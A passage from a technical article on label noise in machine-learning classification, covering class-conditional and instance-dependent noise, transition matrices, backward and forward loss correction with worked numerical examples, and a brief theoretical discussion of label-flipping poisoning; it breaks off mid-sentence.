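# Class-conditional and instance-dependent label noise: loss correction, noise-rate estimation and deliberate label flips

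## Kinds of label noise and what each assumes

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning system. The system learns to sort inputs into classes from a training set of examples, each pairing an input, such as an X-ray, with a label naming its class, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Accurate labels are expensive. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, describe the usual arrangement in medical imaging, where software extracts diagnoses from health records in bulk, with many mistakes, and panels of radiologists verify a small part of the result. Banks similarly use automated fraud alerts, of which investigators can check only a fraction.

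One family of methods leaves the wrong labels in place and adjusts training so that their effect cancels out on average. The adjustment relies on an assumed pattern of errors, for example that 3 in 10 true cases of pneumonia are recorded as healthy regardless of the image, and it works only as well as that assumption fits the actual errors. Two terms help state such assumptions exactly. The *clean label* of an example is its true class, and the *recorded label* is the class given in the training set, whether or not it is correct.

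### Classifiers, losses and the two posteriors

A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns a class, in the simplest case positive or negative. A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is higher for worse predictions. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) defines the *risk* of a classifier as its average loss over the population the examples come from, so the risk under the 0-1 loss is the probability of a misclassification. Because the whole population is not available, training looks for the classifier with the lowest *empirical risk*, the average loss over the training set. This search is very hard with the 0-1 loss because it jumps from 0 to 1, so most methods replace it with a smoother loss such as the log loss, which rises gradually as the model puts more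 probability on the wrong class.

All of this becomes unreliable when labels are wrong, because training can only compare predictions with recorded labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "risk" only for comparisons with clean labels and *disagreement rate* for the average 0-1 loss against labels that may be wrong. A perfect classifier has zero risk, but its disagreement rate is 20% on data with 20% wrong labels.

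An input often does not determine its class. For example, two patients may have X-rays that look alike when only one of them is ill. The *clean posterior*, p(x), is the probability that an example with input x is truly positive. Predicting "positive" when p(x) is above 0.5 and "negative" when it is below gives the fewest mistakes on average. The *noisy posterior*, q(x), is the probability that the recorded label of such an example is positive. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training on recorded labels estimates q, but the user wants p.

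### From random slips to chosen flips

Models of label noise differ in what the probability of an error can depend on. In *symmetric noise*, every label flips with the same probability r, regardless of the input or class. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this idea to learning theory in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, as Kearns (1998) acknowledges in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, and researchers now mostly call it random classification noise. Angluin and Laird's example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight while colleagues search every traveller. Occasionally a search misses contraband, or finds some that was hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage. These mistakes occur independently for each traveller, with an unknown probability below one half.

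Symmetric noise at a rate r below 1/2 does not change which of two rules has the lower risk. Angluin and Laird showed that a rule's disagreement rate with the recorded labels equals r + (1 - 2r) times its risk. At r = 0.2, a rule with a risk of 5% disagrees with 23% of the recorded labels and a rule with a risk of 10% disagrees with 26%. The gap between the rules is smaller than it would be without noise, so detecting it takes a larger sample. In the bound that Diochnos gives, the sufficient sample size grows with 1/(1 - 2r)², which is 2.8 times the noiseless figure at r = 0.2 and 25 times at r = 0.4. Smoother losses do not share this guarantee, and Ghosh and colleagues point to counter-examples for the log loss among others. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, add that mild symmetric noise can reduce simple, typically linear, models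 to something like random guessing, while flexible models with enough data avoid this.

Real sources of exactly symmetric noise are hard to find. Angluin and Laird thought the model suited settings where a reliable mechanism picks the examples and a separate, error-prone one classifies them, but they conceded that a noisy transmission line would garble the input as well as the label. In the customs example, too, there is no reason for a missed stash to be exactly as likely as a planted one.

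*Class-conditional noise* allows the two flip rates to differ. ρ₊ is the chance that a true positive is labeled negative, and ρ₋ is the chance that a true negative is labeled positive. Neither depends on the input beyond its class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of online annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at a fairly constant rate, whatever the photograph's background or angle. Patrini and colleagues cite dog breeds, bird species and narrow categories of clothing, which people without training confuse in nearly every picture. In an extreme case, the analyst has a list of some known positives and treats everything else as negative, so ρ₋ is 0 and ρ₊ is the share of positives missing from the list.

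In a training set of 5,000 true positives and 5,000 true negatives, noise rates of ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 cause, on average, 1,500 positives to be labeled negative and 500 negatives to be labeled positive. The noisy set then has 4,000 positive labels, 500 of them wrong, and 6,000 negative labels, 1,500 of them wrong. One label in five is wrong, and counting labels would give a positive share of 40% instead of the true 50%.

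Patrini and colleagues call the class-conditional model an approximation of real-world corruption, which seems right, since annotators mislabel some wolves more often than others. The model is still the usual starting point, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) defends it on the ground that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs.

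*Instance-dependent noise* lets the flip rates vary with the input, so that ρ₊ and ρ₋ become functions ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). For example, a blurry X-ray is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. Under Massart noise, each input has a single flip rate, the same for both classes, and no rate exceeds a fixed bound below one half. Tsybakov noise relaxes this bound and allows rates arbitrarily close to one half, typically for inputs near the border between the classes, as long as such inputs are rare. Without further assumptions, the recorded labels alone are not enough to determine rates that vary with the input.

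The last kind of label error is deliberate. Diochnos mentions security, finance and online platforms as places where someone may manipulate training data. He distinguishes a *poisoning attack*, in which the attacker picks the examples and works within a budget known in advance, from noise, in which chance decides which examples can be changed and their number has no fixed limit. A *label-flipping attacker* is a poisoner who changes only the labels.

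Under *malicious classification noise*, each label is open to tampering with a fixed probability, the noise rate, and an adversary then decides whether to flip it, possibly using earlier examples. Diochnos shows that a learner who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements can tolerate noise rates close to one half, provided the true rule is among the candidates and the learner knows an upper bound on the rate. If the adversary can instead replace the whole example, input included, no learner can guarantee an error below 10% once the rate reaches about 9%, by a theorem of Kearns and Li that Diochnos reproves.

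So flipping labels at random does limited harm, at least in that setting, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip may do more. With a budget of 2,000 flips, an attacker could flip 1,500 positives and 500 negatives chosen at random from the 10,000 records, which would reproduce the class-conditional example above. The attacker could instead choose all 1,500 positives from one type of record, such as X-rays from one hospital. The overall flip rates would still be 0.3 and 0.1, but the noise would no longer be class-conditional.

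Others in the field use "noise" more loosely than Diochnos does. He classes "nasty noise", in which an adversary sees the whole training set and replaces examples of their choice, as poisoning despite its name. Much of the loss-correction literature builds on *Learning with Noisy Labels*, in which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues motivate the problem with an adversary who has deliberately corrupted the labels. Their mathematics assumes independent flips at two fixed rates, so it covers only an adversary who flips labels at random within each class.

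### The transition matrix and the posterior relation

A table called the *transition matrix*, T, holds all the flip rates of a class-conditional model. In the convention used here, the row gives the true class and the column the recorded class, so that each row sums to 1. For the 10,000 records it looks like this:

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
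| **Truly negative** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table links the two posteriors. An example with input x can end up with a positive recorded label in two ways. Either it is truly positive and keeps its label, which has probability (1 - ρ₊) p(x), or it is truly negative and its label flips, which has probability ρ₋ (1 - p(x)). The sum of the two, after rearrangement, is

q(x) = (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋) p(x) + ρ₋.

With more than two classes, the probability of each recorded class j is likewise a sum over the true classes i, where each term is the probability of i times the entry in row i and column j. In the example, the relation becomes q(x) = 0.6 p(x) + 0.1. The table below compares the example with symmetric noise at r = 0.2, which also makes one label in five false.

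| Clean posterior | Noisy posterior, ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 | Noisy posterior, symmetric r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The noisy posterior q(x) runs from 0.1 to 0.7 and equals 0.4 where the two classes are truly equally likely. A model that learns q and uses the default threshold of 0.5 predicts "positive" only when the clean posterior p(x) exceeds 0.667. An input with a 60% chance of being positive has a noisy posterior of 0.46 and is classified as negative. Natarajan and colleagues give general formulas for this shifted threshold on p, (1/2 - ρ₋)/(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋), and for the threshold on q that corrects it, (1 - ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.4 here. Their corrected losses make the same correction during training. Symmetric noise with flip rate r < 0.5 needs no such correction because, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional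 Label Noise* (2021) shows, q(x) - 0.5 equals (1 - 2r)(p(x) - 0.5), so the two posteriors always fall on the same side of 0.5.

In this example, the misplaced cut affects only inputs whose clean posterior lies between 0.5 and 0.667. If every input determined its class with certainty, as Angluin and Laird assume, the noisy posterior would take only the values 0.1 and 0.7, and a cut at 0.5 would separate the classes without error. The misplaced cut causes more errors when more inputs are ambiguous or the gap between the two noise rates is wider. The noise still preserves the order of the inputs, because q rises whenever p rises. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), on separating gamma rays from hadrons in telescope data, concludes that noisy labels suffice to learn a good scoring function and that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold.

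Zhu and colleagues derive the same relation for instance-dependent noise, with ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) in place of the constants. The correct threshold on q then varies with the input, and q may not rank inputs in the same order as the clean posterior. For example, an easily misread input can have a higher clean posterior than a clear input but a lower noisy posterior. Where the two rates are equal at an input, as in Massart noise, the correct threshold stays at 0.5.

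### Why the flip rates must sum to less than 1

The factor 1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋ is the slope of the line from p to q. If the rates sum to 1, the slope is 0 and the noisy posterior equals ρ₋ for every input, so the recorded labels carry no information about the true class, however many there are. If the rates sum to more than 1, the line slopes downwards and the inputs most likely to be positive are the least likely to be labelled positive. Angluin and Laird made the same point for symmetric noise with error rate r. At r = 1/2 the errors destroy all the information, and above 1/2 the data fit the opposite of the true rule with the smaller error rate 1 - r. The recorded labels can't show which of the two rules is right, so we have to assume one of them.

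The condition restricts only the sum of the two noise rates. Diochnos notes that one rate may exceed one half, which can happen when an earlier model with a systematic bias supplied the labels. With ρ₊ = 0.6 and ρ₋ = 0.1, most positives are labeled negative, but the noisy posterior still increases with the clean one, with slope 0.3, so it ranks the inputs in the same order. The noisy posterior never rises above 0.4, so an uncorrected classifier with a cut at 0.5 would call every input negative, while a cut at 0.25 would recover the right boundary.

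### Two ways of writing T

Papers differ on whether the rows or the columns of the transition matrix represent the true class. Patrini and colleagues use the rows, as do *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) and *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025). *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* and *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) use the columns, so in those papers each column sums to 1.

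Whether the true classes are in the rows or the columns of T can change what an assumption means. Several papers require each diagonal entry of T to be larger than every other entry in its row. With two classes and true classes in the rows, this requires both flip rates to be below one half, which excludes rates of 0.6 and 0.1. With true classes in the columns, the same inequality becomes 1 - ρ₊ > ρ₋, which only requires the rates to sum to less than 1. Anyone who copies a formula from one convention into the other can check for a mistake by applying it to an input that is certainly positive. The noisy probabilities should sum to 1, but if the matrix of the example is transposed, they sum to 0.8. A test on symmetric noise alone will not reveal the mistake, because the matrix then equals its transpose.

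## The unbiased loss estimator

Moving the threshold on the noisy posterior to 0.4 corrects a classifier after training. *Backward correction* instead changes the loss during training, so that training on only the recorded labels still targets the clean posterior. Natarajan and colleagues published the two-class version in 2013 as the "method of unbiased estimators". An estimator is unbiased when its average equals the quantity it estimates, which here is the loss against the clean label. The method requires known flip rates.

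### Solving for the corrected loss

Suppose a model has made a prediction for some input. Let ℓ₊ be the loss of that prediction if the label is positive and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative. The learner replaces them with two new numbers, c₊ for a recorded positive and c₋ for a recorded negative. The average corrected loss equals the clean loss for true positives and for true negatives if

(1 - ρ₊) c₊ + ρ₊ c₋ = ℓ₊

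ρ₋ c₊ + (1 - ρ₋) c₋ = ℓ₋

Multiplying the first equation by 1 - ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, and then subtracting, removes c₋. The factor left in front of c₊ is (1 - ρ₊)(1 - ρ₋) - ρ₊ρ₋, which simplifies to 1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋. The same steps give c₋, and the solution is

c₊ = [(1 - ρ₋) ℓ₊ - ρ₊ ℓ₋] / (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)

c₋ = [(1 - ρ₊) ℓ₋ - ρ₋ ℓ₊] / (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)

Each formula subtracts the loss for the opposite label. Some true positives carry a negative label, and each of them penalises the model for a correct prediction. The subtraction lowers the loss for correct predictions on the positives that kept their label, which offsets those penalties on average.

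Take ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, as in the 10,000 records, and a model that gives the positive class a probability of 0.8. Its log loss is -ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the label is positive and -ln 0.2 = 1.609 if it is negative. The corrected losses are

c₊ = (0.9 × 0.223 - 0.3 × 1.609) / 0.6 = -0.470

c₋ = (0.7 × 1.609 - 0.1 × 0.223) / 0.6 = 1.840

For a true positive, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (-0.470) + 0.3 × 1.840 = 0.223, and for a true negative it is 0.1 × (-0.470) + 0.9 × 1.840 = 1.609. Both match the clean losses. Without the correction, the average loss for a true positive would be 0.639, almost three times the clean loss, although 0.8 is a good prediction for it.

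With more than two classes, Patrini and colleagues put the losses for all possible labels in a column and multiply it by the inverse of the transition matrix, T⁻¹. The proof takes one line. Averaging over the noise multiplies the column by T, and T times T⁻¹ leaves the original losses. For the 10,000 records the inverse is

| | ℓ₊ | ℓ₋ |
|---|---|---|
| **c₊** | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| **c₋** | -0.167 | 1.167 |

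so a recorded positive costs 1.5 ℓ₊ - 0.5 ℓ₋. The argument applies to each record separately. It therefore still holds if the flip rates differ between inputs, provided that someone can supply the right matrix T(x) for each one, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes loss correction in this general form.

### What the correction costs

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average, but not for any single record. Here, a record whose true label is positive has a clean loss of 0.223, but its corrected loss is -0.470 if the label was kept and 1.840 if it was flipped. The difference between the two corrected values is the difference between the clean losses divided by 1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋. In this example it is 1.67 times as large, so the variance due to the flips is 2.8 times that of the uncorrected loss on the same noisy labels. With both rates at 0.45, the difference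 would be ten times that between the clean losses, and the variance a hundred times that of the uncorrected loss.

This spread reappears in the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues. The bound compares the average clean loss of the trained model with that of the best model in the class of candidates. With probability at least 1 - δ, the excess is at most

4 L′ R + 2 √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of records and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the candidates can fit labels assigned by coin tosses. L′ is the steepest slope of the corrected loss, and it is at most (1 + |ρ₊ - ρ₋|) / (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋) times the steepest slope L of the original loss. For rates of 0.3 and 0.1 this factor is 1.2/0.6 = 2. For linear models with bounded weights, R shrinks with the square root of n, so offsetting a doubled slope takes about four times as many records. For the log loss and others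 like it, a low clean loss also implies few misclassifications. The error rate therefore approaches the best possible one if the candidates become more flexible as the data grow.

The last term of this bound does not depend on the noise rates. This looks like an oversight, because the corrected loss also covers a wider range of values than the original. *CCMN* (Xie and Huang, 2021) extends the method to examples with several labels, such as a photograph tagged both "dog" and "beach", and its bound has the factor 1/(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋) in the last term as well.

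A further cost is that the corrected loss can be negative, and with the log loss it has no lower limit. A model that gives a recorded positive a probability of 0.99 has a corrected loss of -2.29, and at 0.999 the figure is -3.45. To see when this does harm, suppose that a share s of the records with a given input have positive labels. With the rates of the example, their average corrected loss is

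[(s - 0.1) / 0.6] ℓ₊ + [(0.7 - s) / 0.6] ℓ₋

With log loss, this is lowest when the model's probability equals (s - 0.1)/0.6, which is the relation between the two posteriors solved for p. This works when s is between 0.1 and 0.7, the range of the noisy posterior. If s exceeds 0.7, the weight on ℓ₋ is negative and the model can lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more certain. Most inputs occur only once in a training set, so their s is either 0 or 1. The correction therefore relies on the model being too simple to treat each record separately, so that it averages over similar ones. A large neural network can often treat each record separately.

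Patrini and colleagues note that T is almost always invertible in practice but may be nearly singular, in which case small errors in T become large errors in T⁻¹. They suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, the matrix for noiseless labels, before inverting it. In the example, an equal mix amounts to assuming noise rates of 0.15 and 0.05. The average loss of a true positive is then 0.483, about 60% of the way from the clean 0.223 to the uncorrected 0.639, so mixing makes the inverse more stable but removes much of the correction. Forward correction avoids the inverse by changing the model's predictions rather than the loss.

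### When the corrected loss stays convex

A convex loss is one whose slope never decreases as the model's score rises. For simple models, convexity guarantees that training can find the best solution without getting stuck in a worse one. The correction subtracts one convex function from another, so the result may not be convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels at every score, because the corrected loss then has that curvature too.

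The log loss meets this condition. Let t be the model's raw score, which the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns into a probability. Then ℓ₋ - ℓ₊ = t, and in the example c₊ = ℓ₊ - 0.5t. The correction only adds a linear term, so it doesn't change the curvature of the loss. At a probability of 0.8, t = 1.386, so c₊ = 0.223 - 0.693 = -0.470, as found above. The squared loss also meets the condition.

The hinge loss, the basis of support vector machines, does not stay convex after correction. It is 1 - t for a positive label and 1 + t for a negative one, with negative values replaced by zero, so it bends at t = 1 for one label and at t = -1 for the other. With the rates of the example, the corrected loss for a recorded positive has a slope of -1.5 below t = -1, then -2 up to t = 1, then -0.5. The drop from -1.5 to -2 breaks convexity. Natarajan and colleagues point out that the average corrected loss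 over many records is still close to the clean risk, which is convex. Minimising the largest convex function that lies below this average therefore gives nearly the best solution, though they say this function is hard to compute in general. Losing convexity matters less for neural networks, because their training problem is not convex even with clean labels.

### What happens when the assumed rates are wrong

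Suppose the analyst assumes rates a₊ and a₋ that may differ from the true ones. With enough data and a flexible model, the corrected log loss leads the model to the probability (q - a₋)/(1 - a₊ - a₋) for an input with noisy posterior q. This exceeds 0.5 when

q > (1 + a₋ - a₊) / 2

The boundary depends only on the difference between the assumed rates, while their sum affects how confident the model is. The table shows the effect of several assumed rates when the true rates are 0.3 and 0.1. Its last column gives the model's probability for an input with a clean posterior of 0.8, and so a noisy posterior of 0.58.

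| Assumed ρ₊ and ρ₋ | Cut on noisy posterior | Equivalent cut on clean posterior | Probability for an input with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 0 (no correction) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Underestimating both noise rates by 0.1 still gives the right decision boundary. An analyst who knows that 20% of the labels are wrong and assumes symmetric noise gets the same boundary as with no correction. Swapping the two rates is worse than doing nothing, since the model then predicts negative for an input that has an 80% chance of being positive.

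Overestimating a noise rate can also let the model's confidence grow without limit, even with unlimited data. If the analyst sets ρ₊ to 0.4, this can happen at every input with a noisy posterior above 0.6, because the weight on ℓ₋ is negative there. Those inputs still end up on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Symmetric noise needs no correction when the goal is plain accuracy, but it does when one kind of error matters more than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that a threshold of δ on the clean posterior corresponds to a threshold of ρ₋ + (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)δ on the noisy one. For example, a clinic that counts a missed case of pneumonia as four times as bad as a false alarm should predict "positive" whenever the clean posterior exceeds 0.2. Under symmetric noise at a rate of 0.2, the matching threshold on the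 noisy posterior is 0.32. If the clinic kept the threshold at 0.2, it would classify practically every patient as ill, because the noisy posterior never falls below 0.2.

The same paper shows that balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a classifier gets right, can be maximized without knowing the noise rates. The best cut on the noisy posterior is the share of recorded positives, which is 40% in the 10,000 records. Because half the records are truly positive, balanced accuracy and plain accuracy coincide there, so 0.4 is also the correct cut for plain accuracy. An analyst who didn't know the true class shares, however, could not tell that the two measures coincide.

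### Class weights and importance weights

Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 paper also gives a simpler method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight that depends only on the recorded label. Recorded positives have weight 1 - α and recorded negatives have weight α, where α is the correct threshold on the noisy posterior. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and recorded negatives count for less because they are more likely to be wrong. With these weights, the 0-1 risk on recorded labels equals the clean risk times (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)/2 plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both.

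The weights are positive, so every convex loss stays convex, including the hinge loss. This result also explained why analysts with only a list of known positives had succeeded in training support vector machines with a heavier penalty for errors on the positives. But the model's probabilities are wrong away from the boundary. In the example, weighted log loss gives 0.67 to an input with a clean posterior of 0.8, though it correctly gives 0.5 to an input at 0.5.

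The method has only one unknown, so Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out records. They did this with noisy held-out labels. By their analysis, the classifier that agrees best with noisy labels thresholds the noisy posterior at 0.5, so given enough data, the procedure should favour no correction over the right one.

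*Importance reweighting* uses a weight that depends on the input as well. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, weight each record by the clean probability of its recorded label divided by the noisy probability. For a recorded positive this is p/q, which they compute from the noisy posterior and the rates as

(q - ρ₋) / [(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋) q]

For a recorded negative, 1 - q replaces q and ρ₊ replaces ρ₋ in the numerator. An input with p = 0.8 and q = 0.58 has weights of 1.38 for a positive label and 0.48 for a negative one. If an input is certainly negative, q is 0.1, and a positive label must be wrong, so it gets a weight of zero.

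For a model that predicts 0.8 at an input where p is also 0.8, the average weighted loss is 0.500, the same as the average backward-corrected loss. The backward-corrected loss matches the clean-label loss on average for each true class separately, whereas the weighted loss matches it only after averaging over all the records at an input. But the weights are never negative, so the loss stays convex and bounded below. Liu and Tao prove that any loss designed for clean labels can be used with importance weights.

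The drawback is that the learner needs an estimate of q for every input as well as the rates. Liu and Tao found that estimating q with a simple probabilistic classifier such as logistic regression did not work well, and they left those results out. Another option is to estimate the density of the inputs directly, which suits data with few dimensions and many records. An error in q matters most where q is close to ρ₋, because the estimated weight can then turn negative.

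### Early experiments

The 2013 experiments of Natarajan and colleagues used small data sets with labels they flipped themselves. On artificial data that a straight line can separate, the corrected log loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels in each class flipped. On a harder set called "banana", a class-weighted support vector machine scored 88.5% at the same noise level, against 90.8% without noise. Because the noise was symmetric, the class weights were equal and the method was an ordinary support vector machine. That result is good evidence that symmetric noise does little harm to a flexible model, but it does not test the correction.

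They also used six public data sets with between 215 and 2,086 records. At noise rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected log loss reached 84.4% accuracy on heart-disease data. The class-weighted support vector machine reached 57.0%, barely above the 56% share of the larger class. On thyroid data the support vector machine did better, with 92.5% against 80.3%. The comparison included three other noise-tolerant algorithms but no uncorrected logistic regression, so it does not show how much the correction contributed.

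A separate test gave the algorithms noise rates that were wrong by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates, and Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the methods were fairly robust to such errors. However, the true rates were equal, and the description suggests that both were shifted by the same amount. If they were shifted in the same direction, they stayed equal and the decision boundary should not have moved, which would make this an easy test.

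Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, compare correcting the training objective with correcting the network's probabilities after training. They use breast-cancer records, with the example's flip rates swapped (ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3). A network trained on the noisy labels without correction scored 92.1%, and one trained on clean labels scored 98.2%. Correcting the training objective raised the 92.1% to 95.6%. Subtracting the flip rates from the uncorrected network's probabilities, which amounts to moving the threshold, gave the same improvement. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, subtracting the rates changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +1.0 percentage points.

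### Losses that need no flip rates

All of these methods need flip rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck to using them in practice before proposing a loss that does without them. For symmetric noise there is an older solution. Ghosh and colleagues call for a loss whose values for the two labels always add up to the same constant K, whatever the model predicts. When a label flips, the loss changes from ℓ to K - ℓ. With flip rate r, the average loss on recorded labels is therefore

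(1 - r) × clean risk + r × (K - clean risk) = (1 - 2r) × clean risk + rK

For any r below one half, the model with the lowest risk on recorded labels also has the lowest clean risk, so there is no need to know r. Backward correction would only rescale such a loss and shift it by a constant.

The 0-1 loss has this property, with K = 1, and so do some smooth approximations, such as the sigmoid loss, which is 1/(1 + eᵗ) for a positive label and 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for a negative one. The log loss does not, because its two values sum to 1.83 at a probability of 0.8 and 4.62 at 0.99. None of the standard convex losses has the property, so a learner who wants this protection faces a harder training problem.

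Symmetric losses also give some protection when the flip rate varies between inputs but stays below one half. If the best classifier has a clean risk of ε under the chosen loss, the one learned from noisy labels has a clean risk of at most ε/(1 - 2m), where m is the highest flip rate. At m = 0.4 that is 5ε. Class-conditional noise makes the flip rates necessary again. Ghosh and colleagues multiply the loss on recorded negatives by (1 - ρ₊ + ρ₋)/(1 - ρ₋ + ρ₊). In the example this is 0.8/1.2, the same ratio as the class weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

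Many later papers concluded that cross-entropy, the log loss for several classes, cannot tolerate symmetric noise because its losses over all the classes do not sum to a constant. Novello and Tonello argue that this misreads the theorem, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary. They prove that cross-entropy tolerates symmetric noise as long as the flip rate is below (k - 1)/k for k classes, which is 90% for ten classes. The proof assumes a network that reaches the optimum of its training objective and so learns the noisy posterior. It does not contradict the counter-examples in which simple models trained with the log loss fail under symmetric noise, because those models may be unable to represent that posterior.

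Real networks trained on finite data also fall short of this optimum. In Novello and Tonello's comparison on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy scored 86.3% with 20% of the labels flipped and 82.7% with 40%. Generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, scored 89.8% and 87.1% on the same data. The mean absolute error does have the constant sum, but networks trained with it tend to learn poorly on difficult data.

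## Forward correction and what happens when a network memorises its labels

*Forward correction* keeps the ordinary loss but changes the prediction that goes into it. The model outputs a probability for each clean class. During training, the learner multiplies these probabilities by the transition matrix to get probabilities for the recorded classes, then computes the loss against the recorded label. Patrini and colleagues adapted the method from an earlier design in which the network learned the matrix as an extra layer. Because that design needed special measures to train well, they fixed the matrix before training the network.

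In the earlier example, the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.8, and the flip rates are 0.3 for positives and 0.1 for negatives. Multiplying by T gives a 0.58 chance of a positive recorded label, so the loss is -ln 0.58 = 0.545 for a recorded positive and -ln 0.42 = 0.868 for a recorded negative. After training, the user leaves out the multiplication because the model's probabilities already refer to the clean classes.

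### Why the minimum is the clean posterior

The log loss is *proper*, which means that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. With unlimited data, the forward-corrected loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability, multiplied by T, equals the noisy posterior q(x). Only p(x) gives q(x) when multiplied by T, so the model's own probability must then be p(x). Patrini and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes, provided that T is invertible.

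This guarantee is weaker than that of backward correction. For a true positive, the forward-corrected loss averages 0.642 in the example, far from the clean loss of 0.223. The two losses share only the location of their minimum, which helps only a model flexible enough to reach it. A simpler model may end up with a different fit from the one it would have reached with clean labels.

### One record and its push on the model

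Training changes the model's scores in small steps, and each record pushes them up or down. With the log loss, the downward push on the positive-class score equals the model's probability for that class minus a target. Without correction, the target for a record labelled negative is 0, so a model that gives the positive class a probability of 0.8 gets a downward push of 0.8.

Forward correction replaces the target with the *reverse posterior*, the probability that the record is truly positive given its label, the flip rates and the model's current prediction, calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose the model predicts 0.8, and 30% of true positives and 10% of true negatives have flipped labels. A true positive with a negative label has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a true negative with a negative label has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A record labelled negative is therefore truly positive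 with probability 0.24/0.42 = 0.57, and the downward push falls from 0.80 to 0.80 - 0.57 = 0.23. For a record labelled positive, the target is 0.97, and the upward push is 0.17 instead of 0.20.

If the clean posterior at this input is 0.8, then 58% of such records push up by 0.17 and 42% push down by 0.23. The pushes cancel, so the model stays at 0.8. Without the correction, they would cancel only if the model predicted 0.58, the noisy posterior.

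### Why practitioners prefer it to backward correction

The forward-corrected loss cannot go to minus infinity. In the example, however confident the model becomes, its probability for a positive recorded label stays between 0.1 and 0.7, so the loss on that label stays between 0.36 and 2.30. Toner and Storkey (2023) add in *Label Noise* that forward correction is easier to implement and usually performs slightly better.

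The difference was often large in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. The table gives test accuracy in percent when the learner was given the exact matrix. In the 60% rows, each image in an affected class had a 60% chance of being labelled as one similar class, such as a truck labelled "automobile".

| Data and noise | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
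| CIFAR-10, 60% to a similar class | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 57.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% to a similar class | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |
| Film reviews, 40% of one class and 5% of the other | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The image results come from single runs, but the pattern is clear. With mild symmetric noise, backward correction did worse than no correction. In the fourth row, forward correction came within half a point of its score without added noise, which was 68.8%. The noise in that row suits the method because most wrong labels are flipped in one known direction, and the learner can use the matrix to reverse them.

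Both corrections have the right minimum with infinite data, so Patrini and colleagues suggest that numerical trouble or harder optimisation explains the difference in their results. Backward correction combines losses with weights that can differ by orders of magnitude. They also suspect a change in the curvature of the loss, but this fits poorly with their own theorem. They proved that backward correction leaves the curvature unchanged in networks with ReLU units, and they give no such guarantee for forward correction.

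### Accuracy falls even with the exact matrix

Many researchers blamed these methods' weak results in practice on poor estimates of T. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested that explanation by giving forward correction the exact T. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 passes over the data, compared with 120 in their standard runs. Test accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, peaked early and then declined until the two were level. They left out backward correction because it is unstable.

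Their explanation starts from a network that *memorises* its labels, meaning that it fits every training label individually, including the wrong ones. Suppose an input occurs once, with a negative label. The forward-corrected loss for the example is then

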